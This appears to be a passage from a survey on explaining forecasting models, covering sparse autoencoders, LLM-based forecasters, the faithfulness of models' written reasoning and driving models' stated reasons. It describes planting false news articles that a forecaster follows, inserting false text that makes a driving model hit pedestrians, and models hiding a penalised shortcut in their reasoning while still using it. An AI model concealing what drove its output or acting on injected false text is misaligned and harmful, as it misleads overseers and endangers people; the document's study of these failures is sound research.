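Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that a researcher didn't think to look for. The method assumes that a network spreads each property over many hidden numbers and uses each number for many properties. If so, a list of features longer than the list of hidden numbers, with only a few features active at once, would be easier to interpret.

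Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a time-series foundation model with 710 million parameters. At each of six places in the network, the method works as follows:

1. Multiply the 1,024 hidden numbers by a table of weights to get 8,192 feature scores.
2. Keep the 64 largest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply those 64 by a second table of weights to rebuild the original 1,024 numbers.

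Training adjusts both tables to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals, without specifying what any feature should mean. To name the features afterwards, Mishra ran Chronos on artificial series with known properties and checked which features rose and fell with properties such as a sudden jump in level.

He then removed features one at a time, put the rebuilt hidden state back into the network and measured the forecast error. He did this 392 times in three layers of the encoder, the half of Chronos that processes the history, and the error increased every time. He also removed the features cumulatively, up to 64 at once.

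| Encoder layer | Average increase in error from removing one feature | Largest increase | Error as up to 64 features go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.05 | 26.32 | Rises from 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Middle | 5.15 | 38.61 | Rises from 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Last | 3.73 | 11.65 | Falls from 3.62 to 2.73 |

The middle layer of Chronos mattered most to its forecasts, but the last layer had by far the most features with recognizable meanings. An explanation that listed the most recognizable features would therefore have focused on the wrong layer. Nearly half of the features Mishra could name in the middle layer responded to upward jumps in level, and very few responded to seasonal patterns. The last layer had 1,439 features for seasonality, yet forecasts improved when he removed 64 of the layer's features. He suggests that some of these features help with other kinds of series but worsen forecasts on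 the electrical transformer readings he used.

The finding that all 392 ablations did harm is less convincing. In a larger run on the last layer, removing any one of 200 features increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But as Mishra removed all 200 cumulatively, the error stayed at about 3.6. The reason could be that the rebuilt hidden state is an imperfect copy, which adds about 2.4 to the error whichever feature is missing. Comparing each ablation with the complete rebuilt copy, instead of with the original model, would separate the effect of removing a feature from the error caused by rebuilding.

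An imperfect copy cannot explain the largest effects in the middle layer, where the worst ablation did about 30 times as much damage as the median one. Even so, the effects in that layer are not additive, since removing one feature increased the error by more than the total error after removing 64 features. Mishra describes these runs, which used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each, as statistically limited. He could not name 82.8% of the features.

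### Clinical concepts in intensive care

Doctors need features that correspond to something they recognize, which usually involves several measurements over several hours. To produce such features, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, gave each of the autoencoder's 1,280 features a short list of measurements and up to four time windows in which it can be active. A second component estimates which features drove the forecast for a particular patient.

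They applied it to five models that use the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to forecast death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than a week. Features linked to high mortality corresponded to respiratory failure and to shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. Features that lowered the forecast risk corresponded to stable circulation and normal blood acidity. A language model wrote the labels, and four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of them, with average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5.

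High ratings could mean only that the labels sound medical. But the forecasts also got worse faster when Yeo and colleagues removed features in order of estimated importance than when they removed them in random order, which is evidence that the models used these features. When they repeated the process from scratch, the matching features shared 77% of their measurements, so the list is fairly stable but not unique.

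This kind of inspection could have helped with the pneumonia models, because a developer who finds "asthma" among the features that lower the risk of death would know to ask why. But the intensive care models are specialized and were built from two databases with fewer than 50,000 stays each, so the method may not work as well on much larger pretrained models.

The approach becomes riskier when a language model turns the features into a paragraph for a doctor. Clinicians mostly preferred these paragraphs to ones based on ordinary attribution scores, but rated both kinds about equally faithful. Without the feature labels, the paragraphs no longer had a clear advantage. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model's medical knowledge lets it write a fluent explanation from any source, whether or not the explanation reflects the forecaster's reasoning.

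### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights show how much each token draws on the others, but they only partly explain a forecast, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. In the first section's example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 became weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were the single numbers 1, 10 and 0, the first token would contribute 0.67 to the result and the second 2.4, although the first has almost three times the weight. After a few layers, each token's vector is also a mixture of many others, so a high weight on Tuesday's token doesn't necessarily mean that Tuesday's measurement mattered.

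Yeo and colleagues tested how well attention weights identify the measurements that matter to a forecast. They replaced the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other value for the same measurement, then scored how much the forecast changed. For one model, attention scored 0.051, slightly better than Integrated Gradients at 0.049. For a pretrained transformer, attention scored 0.019, well below Integrated Gradients at 0.051 but above random rankings at 0.003. Attention weights therefore contain some information about what mattered, but the amount depends on the model.

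### Does GPT-2 summarize a series?

*One Fits All* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2023) makes the much broader proposal that attention has learned a general operation similar to principal component analysis (PCA). The proposal is meant to explain why the paper's forecaster, FPT, works. FPT uses the first six layers of GPT-2 and freezes the attention and feed-forward parts at the values they had after training on text. Only the input and output layers, the position markers and some rescaling steps are trained on the time series. This explanation is the only global one that Ye and colleagues found in their survey.

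PCA finds the few directions in which data vary most and describes each observation by its position along them. For hourly temperatures, two numbers a day might capture most of the variation, such as how warm the day was and the gap between day and night. If GPT-2's attention does something like this, it could be useful for both text and electricity demand.

In GPT-2 with random weights, the vectors for different patches of a series stay dissimilar, with cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. With the trained weights, they become more alike in deeper layers, and their cosine similarities exceed 0.9 in the last. This would happen if attention projected every vector onto a few main directions, as PCA does. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced attention with PCA. But many operations make vectors more alike, including plain averaging, so the match doesn't show that attention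 works like PCA in particular.

They also offer a theorem. If the inputs center on zero and the attention weights are small, minimizing an approximate measure of how sensitive attention is to its input gives

A = Σ (1/λᵢ) vᵢvᵢᵀ

where A combines the query and key weights, the vᵢ are the main directions of the data and λᵢ measures the variation along each. The mathematics describes an idealized case. GPT-2's developers trained it to predict words, not to minimize this sensitivity. The solution also depends on the main directions of the particular input, whereas FPT's attention weights are fixed before it receives any series. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) describes how to construct a transformer that calculates principal components, but that only means a transformer can do so, not that GPT-2 does.

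### Removing the language model

A year later, in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took the language model out of FPT and two similar forecasters, Time-LLM and CALF. They tried removing it, replacing it with one attention layer, and replacing it with one small transformer block, retraining the forecaster each time. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one of these simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and FPT in 19.

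If all four versions of FPT were equally good, one of the three simpler ones would come first by luck three-quarters of the time, or in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons. So the language model made no clear difference to FPT's accuracy, but the count is not evidence that it reduced accuracy. The case against Time-LLM is stronger, especially because it took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, compared with about two minutes for the simpler versions.

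Tan and colleagues also replaced CALF's pretrained weights with random ones and trained the model from there. This version had the lowest error more often than the original (8 times versus 3). Shuffling the input history generally hurt forecasters with language models no more than those without, so there was no sign that GPT-2's skill with word order had carried over to forecasting.

The earlier paper had reported the opposite. On the transformer readings, Zhou and colleagues reported a squared error of 0.427 for FPT, against 1.326 without pretraining. They label this as a test on 10% of the training data, but 0.427 is also FPT's result on the full data, and elsewhere they report 0.590 for 10%. An error of 0.590 would still be a large improvement on 1.326, though it applies when data are scarce. Tan and colleagues also tested with 10% of the data and found no advantage from the language models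 in Time-LLM or CALF.

These results don't strictly refute the PCA claim. Tan and colleagues retrained each forecaster after removing the language model, which showed that another model can do as well without it. The original FPT may still depend on GPT-2's attention, and that attention may still resemble PCA. But the claim was meant to explain why a model trained on text forecasts so well, and there is much less to explain if the text training makes no difference.

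### The dispute since 2024

Later studies disagree, partly because they test different things. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained the language model T5 on numerical series, starting from either its language weights or random ones. The language weights gave lower errors, and the gap remained at the end of training. However, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions was better at language tasks but did worse on numerical series than the plain version. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) similarly found that replacing GPT-2 with newer and larger models increased the errors.

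The most direct reply to Tan and colleagues is *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* by Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), who argue that earlier tests were too small and too similar to the training data. They trained forecasters containing the whole of GPT-2 on 55 datasets together, then tested them on 10 of those datasets and 7 new ones. In their preferred design, which first translates the series into combinations of word vectors, the pretrained version had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 datasets used in training and 6 of the 7 new ones.

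Chance alone would produce a count of 12 or more out of 17 about 7% of the time, so the count is not decisive by itself. But some of the differences are large. On NASDAQ share data, which the model had not seen in training, the squared error was 0.735 with GPT-2 and 1.854 without it. On electricity use, a familiar dataset, removing GPT-2 reduced the error from 0.168 to 0.158. Qiu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most when the statistical properties of a series change over time.

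They also trained a switch that sends each patch of a series either through GPT-2 or around it. For exchange rates, 70% of patches went through GPT-2, compared with 31% when its weights were random. The share was 17% for one set of hourly electrical transformer readings and 64% for another. These shares help explain forecasts because they indicate where a forecaster relies on its language model, which overall accuracy cannot show.

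*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review from August, calls the evidence mixed. It adds that an experiment that removes the language model but also changes the input layers or the amount of tuning tests a different system, so it doesn't measure the value of language training. *Chronicle* (2026) responds to the negative results by training one model on text and time series together from the start, instead of attaching series to a finished language model. On current evidence, text training can probably help with unfamiliar or changeable series, but probably adds little on the standard benchmarks where most of these forecasters earned their reputations.

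### When an explanation appeals to knowledge of language

Ye and colleagues list reasoning and explainability among the benefits of adapting language models to time series. People may explain such a model's forecast by assuming it reflects something in the training text. If a forecaster built on GPT-2 predicts more flu in December, for example, they might attribute the prediction to text saying that flu spreads in winter.

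This explanation must be false for FPT, which receives only numbers and nothing to indicate that they concern flu. Pretraining can help without supplying any facts. Riachi and colleagues suggest that it may give the network a good starting point for learning patterns over time, or that the benefit may come from the larger amount of training.

Closeness between a time series and words in the model's hidden states is also not enough to show that the model has captured what the series is about. *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (2025) found that GPT-2's pretrained attention and rescaling steps pull series towards the region that language occupies. When either step had random weights, series and language stayed clearly apart. The closeness may therefore be a side effect of the pretrained weights.

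Qiu and colleagues' forecasters receive text that includes a description of the dataset and statistics calculated from the series. Leaving out the text made them less accurate, especially on new datasets, but the statistics may account for some of the benefit. A cleaner test would keep the numbers and statistics the same and change the description, for example from flu cases to electricity demand. If the forecast stays the same, the model did not use knowledge about flu to produce it, even if it can answer questions about flu.

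## Reasons the forecaster writes for itself

A hospital manager can't ask TimesFM-3 why it forecasts 108 patients for tomorrow, because the model accepts and returns only numbers. FPT, which is built from GPT-2 but no longer reads or writes words, has the same limitation. A language model that answers in words seems much easier to explain, because users can ask it for its reasons as well as its forecast.

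The model writes these reasons as it writes any other text, one likely token after another, and nothing in this process checks them against the computation behind the forecast. They may describe that computation accurately, since some of the same hidden states can feed into both the forecast and the reasons, but they may also be only what a knowledgeable person would say about a similar case.

### Early forecasts with reasons attached

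Researchers began to treat such answers as explanations soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Where Would I Go Next?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to predict the next place a person would go and give a reason. They gave the model 40 earlier stays and the five most recent ones, each in a form like "17:30, Tuesday, 35 minutes, place 1". On GPS records from 45 people, the model's first choice was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the best earlier method.

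Wang and colleagues asked for reasons partly to make the results interpretable, but their prompt also told the model to consider the person's long-term habits, recent movements and the time of the next stay. A reason that mentions these three things may only be repeating the instructions. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, tested more than 15 language models on similar forecasts and concluded that models of any size "can explain their decision". If this means only that the models can write a reason, the standard is easy to meet, because a model that guesses can write one too.

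In finance, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Data Meets LLM*, called language models "natural explainers". They gave GPT-4 several weeks of news summaries and price changes for a company in the NASDAQ-100 share index. GPT-4 then predicted the next week's news and the share's return, and the predicted news served as the explanation for the predicted return. For Apple in the first week of May 2023, the predicted news included concern about falling PC shipments and anticipation of a new headset. The explanation was therefore a second forecast, and even if it had come true, that would not show that GPT-4 had used it to predict the return.

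*Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) includes a prompt that asks ChatGPT 5 for a seven-day bitcoin outlook and tells it to use only a single price chart as evidence. The model's reasons would therefore probably mention only the chart, even if its training on years of writing about bitcoin had also affected the outlook.

### Putting another model's scores into words

A language model can also explain another model's forecast. Suppose a forecast of household electricity use has SHAP scores of +0.23 for last week's consumption and −0.15 for the time of year. A language model could turn these into "You used a lot last week, which raises the forecast, but people usually use less at this time of year." This explanation may be wrong because the scores misrepresent the forecaster or because the sentence misrepresents the scores. The second error is fairly easy to check for by comparing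 the sentence with the scores.

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models write 660 explanations of this kind for weekly electricity forecasts. Some of the models received SHAP or LIME scores, and others received only the forecast, the inputs and the forecaster's overall accuracy. Two further language models then rated the texts from 1 to 5. Explanations written with SHAP or LIME scores averaged 4.28, and those written without any averaged 4.24. Even the ratings for accuracy, which was supposed to measure agreement with the scores, averaged 4.49 without them and 4.53 with SHAP. A high rating from these judges is therefore very weak evidence that a text describes what drove the forecast.

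Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, generate explanations without involving the forecaster. Their system takes a finished forecast of the NASDAQ-100 or of freight prices, learns from old analysts' reports which factors experts usually mention, and writes an explanation supported by retrieved evidence. One such factor was a rise in the share of Americans looking for work, from 19.4% to 28.4% in a year. Mundhra and colleagues rate the explanations on readability, consistency and persuasiveness. Requiring evidence should reduce false statements about the economy, but an explanation could cite job hunting even if the forecaster had received only past prices, so "justification" would be a better term than "explanation".

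Describing a series does not explain a forecast either. In *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to describe the trend, noise and extremes of artificial series. Both models identified the trend correctly in all 20 test series, but neither made a forecast.

### Removing one news article at a time

The most detailed test of a forecaster's own reasons is the July 2026 study by Sarfati and colleagues, which, as mentioned earlier, found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B is overconfident. The model answers questions such as where a court hearing will take place. It usually receives up to five news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with an estimated probability that it is correct. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, compared with 26 to 33%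 when they did not.

Faithful reasoning should therefore change when an influential article is removed. Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions, removed one article at a time from the prompt and ran each version three times. They compared the average stated probability across those runs with the average across three runs of the original prompt. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond its usual variation between runs of the same prompt.

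This produced 1,303 pairs of question and removed article. In 460 of them, the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the pairs, changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

The 23% is a rough estimate, because text similarity is a crude measure of whether reasons have changed. The researchers averaged a score for shared words and a score for shared sequences of characters. Changing "the minister denied it, so she will probably stay" to "the minister denied it, but she will probably go" reverses the conclusion but barely lowers either score. A paraphrase that gives the same reasons could lower both more.

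Chance may also account for some of the 460 shifts. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the stated probability for one prompt varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of

6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.9 points

and would exceed five points about 31% of the time even if nobody removed anything. In such cases there would be no influence for the reasoning to leave out. On the other hand, the probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If removing an article changed the answer from one court to another but left the confidence at 60%, this test would record no change in the forecast.

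### Planting a false article

The researchers also added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the articles and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned them.

| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The forecast followed the false article and the reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| The reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it | 14.7% |
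| The forecast followed the article and the reasoning never mentioned it | 2.5% |

The 2.5% amounts to only 12 questions. It is also a lenient measure, because a question counted as "mentioned" if any of its three runs cited the article. Of the individual runs that followed the false article, about 4% did not cite it.

The 2.5% and the 23% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the model discloses false evidence more readily than real evidence. One is a share of all questions, and the other is a share of the removals that clearly moved the forecast. The researchers also measured disclosure differently, looking for a citation in one test and for changed wording in the other. A planted article is probably easier to notice too, since its author meant it to change the answer, while a real article may repeat what the other four report.

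The model followed a false article in more than four-fifths of the questions, and it relied on almost anything plausible. Its reasoning mostly showed what it had relied on, so a user who read it would usually have found the false source.

### Answers without reasoning

If the written reasoning produces the forecast, preventing the model from writing it should often change the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B by inserting an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer at once. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from another news source. The model's stated confidence with and without reasoning was also strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test.

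Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 points. It mostly made the model more confident in the answer it already favored. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases, and in 72% the model still gave the same wrong answer.

When the answers match, the model didn't need the written steps to reach its answer, so people should not assume that the steps record how it got there. The reasoning could still be true. The model might rely on the same article whether or not it writes about it, much as an experienced doctor might recognize an illness immediately and then list the symptoms. The other third of the answers may depend more on the reasoning, although some of those differences could be chance, since answers also vary between ordinary runs.

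The researchers could tell when to skip the reasoning by measuring how widely the model's immediate answers were spread. Skipping it cut the generated text by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. An operator who did this would save money, but users would lose the only reasons they can read.

### A probe for confidence

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the 8B model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer would turn out to be correct. They compared the best-calibrated probe with the model's stated confidence by calibration error:

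error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

where each group contains forecasts with similar confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts at 50% confidence, of which 45% are correct, and 40 at 90%, of which 70% are correct. Its error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The probe's error was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. When the model said 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

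The probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, however, with an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758 for stated confidence. This suggests a simpler remedy, which is to replace each stated confidence with how often the model has been right at that level, so that a stated 93% is reported as 70%. In the study's separate test on math problems, which used a model the researchers had trained to state its confidence, this kind of correction was slightly better calibrated than a probe. The evidence for probes is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose language model, where a probe raised the AUC on forecasting questions from 0.691 to 0.783 and reduced the calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102.

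The researchers then used a similar probe as a "lie detector". When they removed or planted an article, the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the stated probability, and both moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, they still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time. The probe therefore tracked shifts in the forecast much better than the wording did, although the probe's 0.565 covers both removed and planted articles, while the wording's 0.215 covers only removed ones.

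"Lie detector" is too strong a name for this probe. It estimates whether an answer is correct, so it is not very surprising that its estimate shifts when the model's confidence does. It can indicate that something has changed, but not which article caused the change, and anyone who has already rerun the forecast without an article can see the shift directly. A probe that identified which article the model was relying on would be much closer to an explanation.

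All the authors work for either Eternis, which developed the forecaster, or Goodfire, whose AI agent ran the experiments under human supervision. Goodfire has an interest in showing that its kind of research is useful, but that is no reason to dismiss the results, some of which are unflattering to the forecaster. It would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the experiments with more runs per prompt and with people judging whether the reasons had changed.

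### Can a reader predict the forecast?

Another way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict what the forecaster will do, a property called simulatability. The explanation "The forecast closes a fifth of the gap to 100 every day" makes the hospital's formula easy to predict. "Demand should ease as conditions normalize" sounds reasonable but barely helps anyone predict the forecast.

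In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure this in two ways for numerical series. Both methods usually use GPT-4 in place of a human reader.

- **Direct simulatability.** A language model sees a series and its forecast and writes an explanation. The reader sees the series and the explanation, but not the forecast, and tries to predict the forecast.
- **Synthetic simulatability.** GPT-4 writes a program that generates a new series to fit the explanation. The forecaster forecasts the new series, and the reader tries to predict that forecast from the old explanation.

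The writer has seen the forecast, so "the forecast falls to 80" would get an excellent score on the direct test without explaining anything. The synthetic test makes it harder to score well by restating the forecast, since the new series needs a new one.

As a check, Aksu and colleagues also generated explanations for random forecasts. The table shows the reader's error in the direct test on one collection of yearly series. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

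| Forecaster | No explanation | Explanation of a random forecast | Explanation of the real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (classical formula) | 0.467 | 0.435 | 0.393 |
| DeepAR (neural network) | 0.416 | 0.369 | 0.328 |
| Moirai (time-series foundation model) | 0.730 | 0.599 | 0.587 |

Explanations of the real forecast always helped most, but for Moirai, explanations of a random forecast achieved about 92% of that improvement. Aksu and colleagues suggest that this is because their method is designed to write explanations that help with forecasting. The texts describe trends and cycles in the history, which helps a reader predict the output of any sensible forecaster. Very little of the benefit came from information about Moirai's own forecast.

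The result also depends on the reader. When Llama-3 replaced GPT-4 as the reader, explanations made little difference and sometimes increased the error. In a small study with 20 series, people's predictions improved by 5% with explanations that the automatic tests had rated useful and got 11% worse with the others, so the tests seem to identify explanations that help people too. Simulatability is a useful minimum standard, but a reader can predict a forecast correctly for the wrong reason, just as a surrogate can match a model while relying on a different input.

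### Scoring the quality of the reasoning

TFRBench, the 2026 benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models struggled, aims instead to rate a forecaster's reasoning. Ahamed and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to score the reasoning from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the domain, the correctness of its forecast, its use of relevant events, and the match between its words and its numbers. Gemini compares the reasoning with a reference written by another system that knew about later events, such as company earnings. The benchmark keeps a reference only if it led to a better forecast than repeating the last season's values.

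These ratings measure whether the reasoning resembles a good analysis, not whether it is faithful. Suppose a model forecasts a rise in Apple's shares only because they rose last week, but writes that a product launch will lift them. If the launch takes place, the reasoning may score well. The rating for matching words and numbers comes closest to testing faithfulness. It would detect a model that predicts a rise in words and a fall in numbers, but not the invented reason in this example. *WorldReasoner*, an evaluation from June 2026, examines whether agents forecast world events with valid reasoning, which is also different from whether their reasoning is faithful.

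TFRBench provides some evidence that writing reasons can affect a forecast. When Gemini 3 Pro had to reason in writing before forecasting solar power, its error fell from 1.037 to 0.834, where 1 is roughly the error of repeating the last season. For Amazon's share price, written reasoning raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", meaning that models invent causal stories that make their forecasts worse. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "a sharp rise after the holiday" with "no change after the holiday", and see whether the forecast changes to match.

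### Training for consistent explanations

If a model's reasons don't match its forecasts, developers might train it until they do. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tried this with two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions. They used LIME to score how much each word in a question affected the model's answer and how much it affected the model's explanation. If the two sets of scores ranked the words similarly, they counted the explanation as consistent. In one example, the model chose "windy" in a question about sailing. Its most consistent explanation relied on the word "sails", as the answer had, while its least consistent one discussed calm seas.

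For each question, the researchers generated five explanations and trained the model to prefer the most consistent one over the least consistent. On one set of questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206, with almost no effect on accuracy. When they trained the model only to imitate the most consistent explanations, the correlation fell to 0.107.

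The improvement also depended on the attribution method. Training with LIME barely improved consistency as measured by Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. The same explanation ranked as the most consistent of the five under both methods only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A developer therefore has to decide which method to trust before training, and the results give no reason to prefer either.

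An explanation can be perfectly consistent in this sense and still be false. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's age and writes, "Age played no part in this decision." The word "age" strongly affects both the refusal and the sentence, so the explanation could score very well. The method described earlier, which trains a model on corrected statements about what it used, addresses this problem more directly because it checks the explanation's claims.

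Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalize a model for mentioning a shortcut, it may stop mentioning the shortcut but keep taking it. For example, if a bank penalized its forecaster for writing about applicants' postcodes, the forecaster might leave postcodes out of its explanations but still use them in its forecasts.

### How much weight to give the text

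The best argument for keeping imperfect reasoning text is that people can often find problems just by reading it. In the planted-article test, a reader could have found the false source in most cases without access to the model's hidden states. The text also helps analysts choose what to test. If a forecast came from 50 documents and the reasoning mentions two, an analyst can start by removing those two.

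Omissions matter less to someone who can read many forecasts. Suppose a real influence is missing from the written reasoning one time in four. A developer who reads 20 forecasts affected by the same influence will almost certainly find it in at least one, unless the model consistently leaves out that kind of influence. A loan applicant has only one forecast to read, so they have a 25% chance of not finding out what counted against them.

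The reasons a forecaster writes are much less convincing as an explanation of an individual decision. It can reach most of its answers without writing any reasons, and what it writes can stay the same when an important source of information is removed. Readers also can't be relied on to catch faulty reasons, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment usually followed a correct diagnosis even when the reasoning behind it was wrong. In the credit-scoring study, language models' accounts of how they used their inputs were mostly no better than guesses.

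A lender or hospital should test a model's written reason before giving it to an applicant or patient. Suppose the reason for an applicant's higher risk of default is a news report about layoffs at their employer. The lender can run the model with and without every document that mentions the layoffs, enough times to average out the noise. If the forecast stays the same, the lender shouldn't give the layoffs as a reason, even if they sound like a sensible one.

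## Reasons stated by driving models

Researchers can test the reasons a driving model states by changing something and running the model again. Because the model forecasts a path, they can measure the effect in meters. Most of these tests concern Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each have about ten billion parameters and share a basic design. The model receives recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's movement. Its language part writes one sentence, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is moving slowly ahead." The path decoder then produces 64 positions, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, that path is about 89 meters long.

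The path decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into a path over several passes. In each pass, it attends to image features and to the keys and values that the language part computed for its sentence. The sentence can therefore affect the path, but the decoder could also produce the path from the images alone.

According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), training on reasoning text should help a driving model explain the causes of its actions and improve its path. Earlier training sets often contained remarks with no bearing on what the car did, or causes that appeared only later in the recording. NVIDIA's summary of the paper says the company therefore built a new set, Chain of Causation, using both automatic labeling and human work. Each example pairs a driving decision with only the factors that motivated it. Because these examples explain recorded drives, training on them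 teaches a model what a good reason for a maneuver looks like but does not guarantee that the model's own path depends on the reasons it writes.

NVIDIA tried to strengthen the connection between reasoning and path in Alpamayo 1.5 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. According to *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the score covers the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the path, and the agreement between them. In NVIDIA's tests, rewarding the reasoning alone had made the paths less accurate.

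### Two separate questions

Suppose Alpamayo writes that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. We can ask whether it would have produced a different path if it had written a different reason, and whether the reason would change if the pedestrian were not there.

Whether a driving model's stated reason is true is a separate question from whether it influenced the car's action. If the car brakes because the sentence mentions a pedestrian who doesn't exist, the sentence is a faithful explanation of a bad decision. If the pedestrian is real but the path decoder reacted only to the images, the sentence describes the street correctly but didn't cause the braking. Checking whether the car stops whenever the text mentions stopping doesn't answer either question, because a red light could cause the text and the stop separately.

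### ORION's misleading agreement

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber showed in *VLADriveBench* (June 2026) how misleading such agreement can be. They tested both Alpamayo models and ORION, another openly available driving model, in the CARLA simulator. ORION answers three questions in text before it plans: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do.

The researchers first checked whether the text and the path agreed about speeding up, slowing down or keeping the same speed. ORION's text and path agreed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian and 13% at medium range from a car blocking the lane. These figures are low partly because Alpamayo often slowed to a crawl early and then kept writing that it should slow down.

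They then replaced only the text. As a check, they removed each model's own text and put it back the same way, which left the path essentially unchanged. For ORION, they took a text the model had written just before braking and inserted it at every step along an empty city street.

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps where the path became shorter | Average change in distance after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
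| The original text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The original text described a clear road and advised keeping the same speed. Texts warning of a pedestrian in the lane, an animal or a red light made the path about 0.2 meters longer. When the simulated car drove with these warnings inserted throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 to more than 8 meters a second.

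So ORION's text affects its path, but apparently not through what the text means. A crash investigator could read logs in which the text nearly always matched the car's behavior and still learn nothing about why the car behaved that way.

### False reports and real obstacles

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted sentences, with small effects in the right directions. On the same empty street, Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a stationary car blocking the lane, which shortened the planned distance two seconds ahead by an average of 0.39 meters. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 meters, and one about a clear road and the need to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 meters.

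The effects added up when the false report was inserted at every step, because each new plan started at a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds, the car had traveled 20.1 meters less than it otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). With the false pedestrian, the difference was 14.9 meters.

On a suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 generated sentences about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers inserted the sentence about accelerating, it finished every time. This suggests that the false sentences had kept it from finishing.

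The older Alpamayo-R1 responded much less. The false car shortened its path by 0.07 meters and the false pedestrian by 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger effect in the newer model to reinforcement learning, but they note that the newer model also has a better vision-language model and more training data, so the cause is not certain.

In the most worrying test, the simulation contained actual obstacles, and Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for them when nobody interfered. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the sentence about a clear road, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The researchers conclude that text can override what the cameras show when the obstacle is less visually prominent.

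When a model's path depends more on its stated reason, the reason explains the path better, but a false reason also becomes more dangerous. A false statement that the road is clear would be less dangerous in ORION, but ORION's sentences are useless as explanations.

### Editing reasons on recorded roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea used recordings of real roads instead of a simulator in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They edited the reasons stated by four models and measured how far each model's planned path moved. NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models planned paths for 349 driving events from the company's own dataset.

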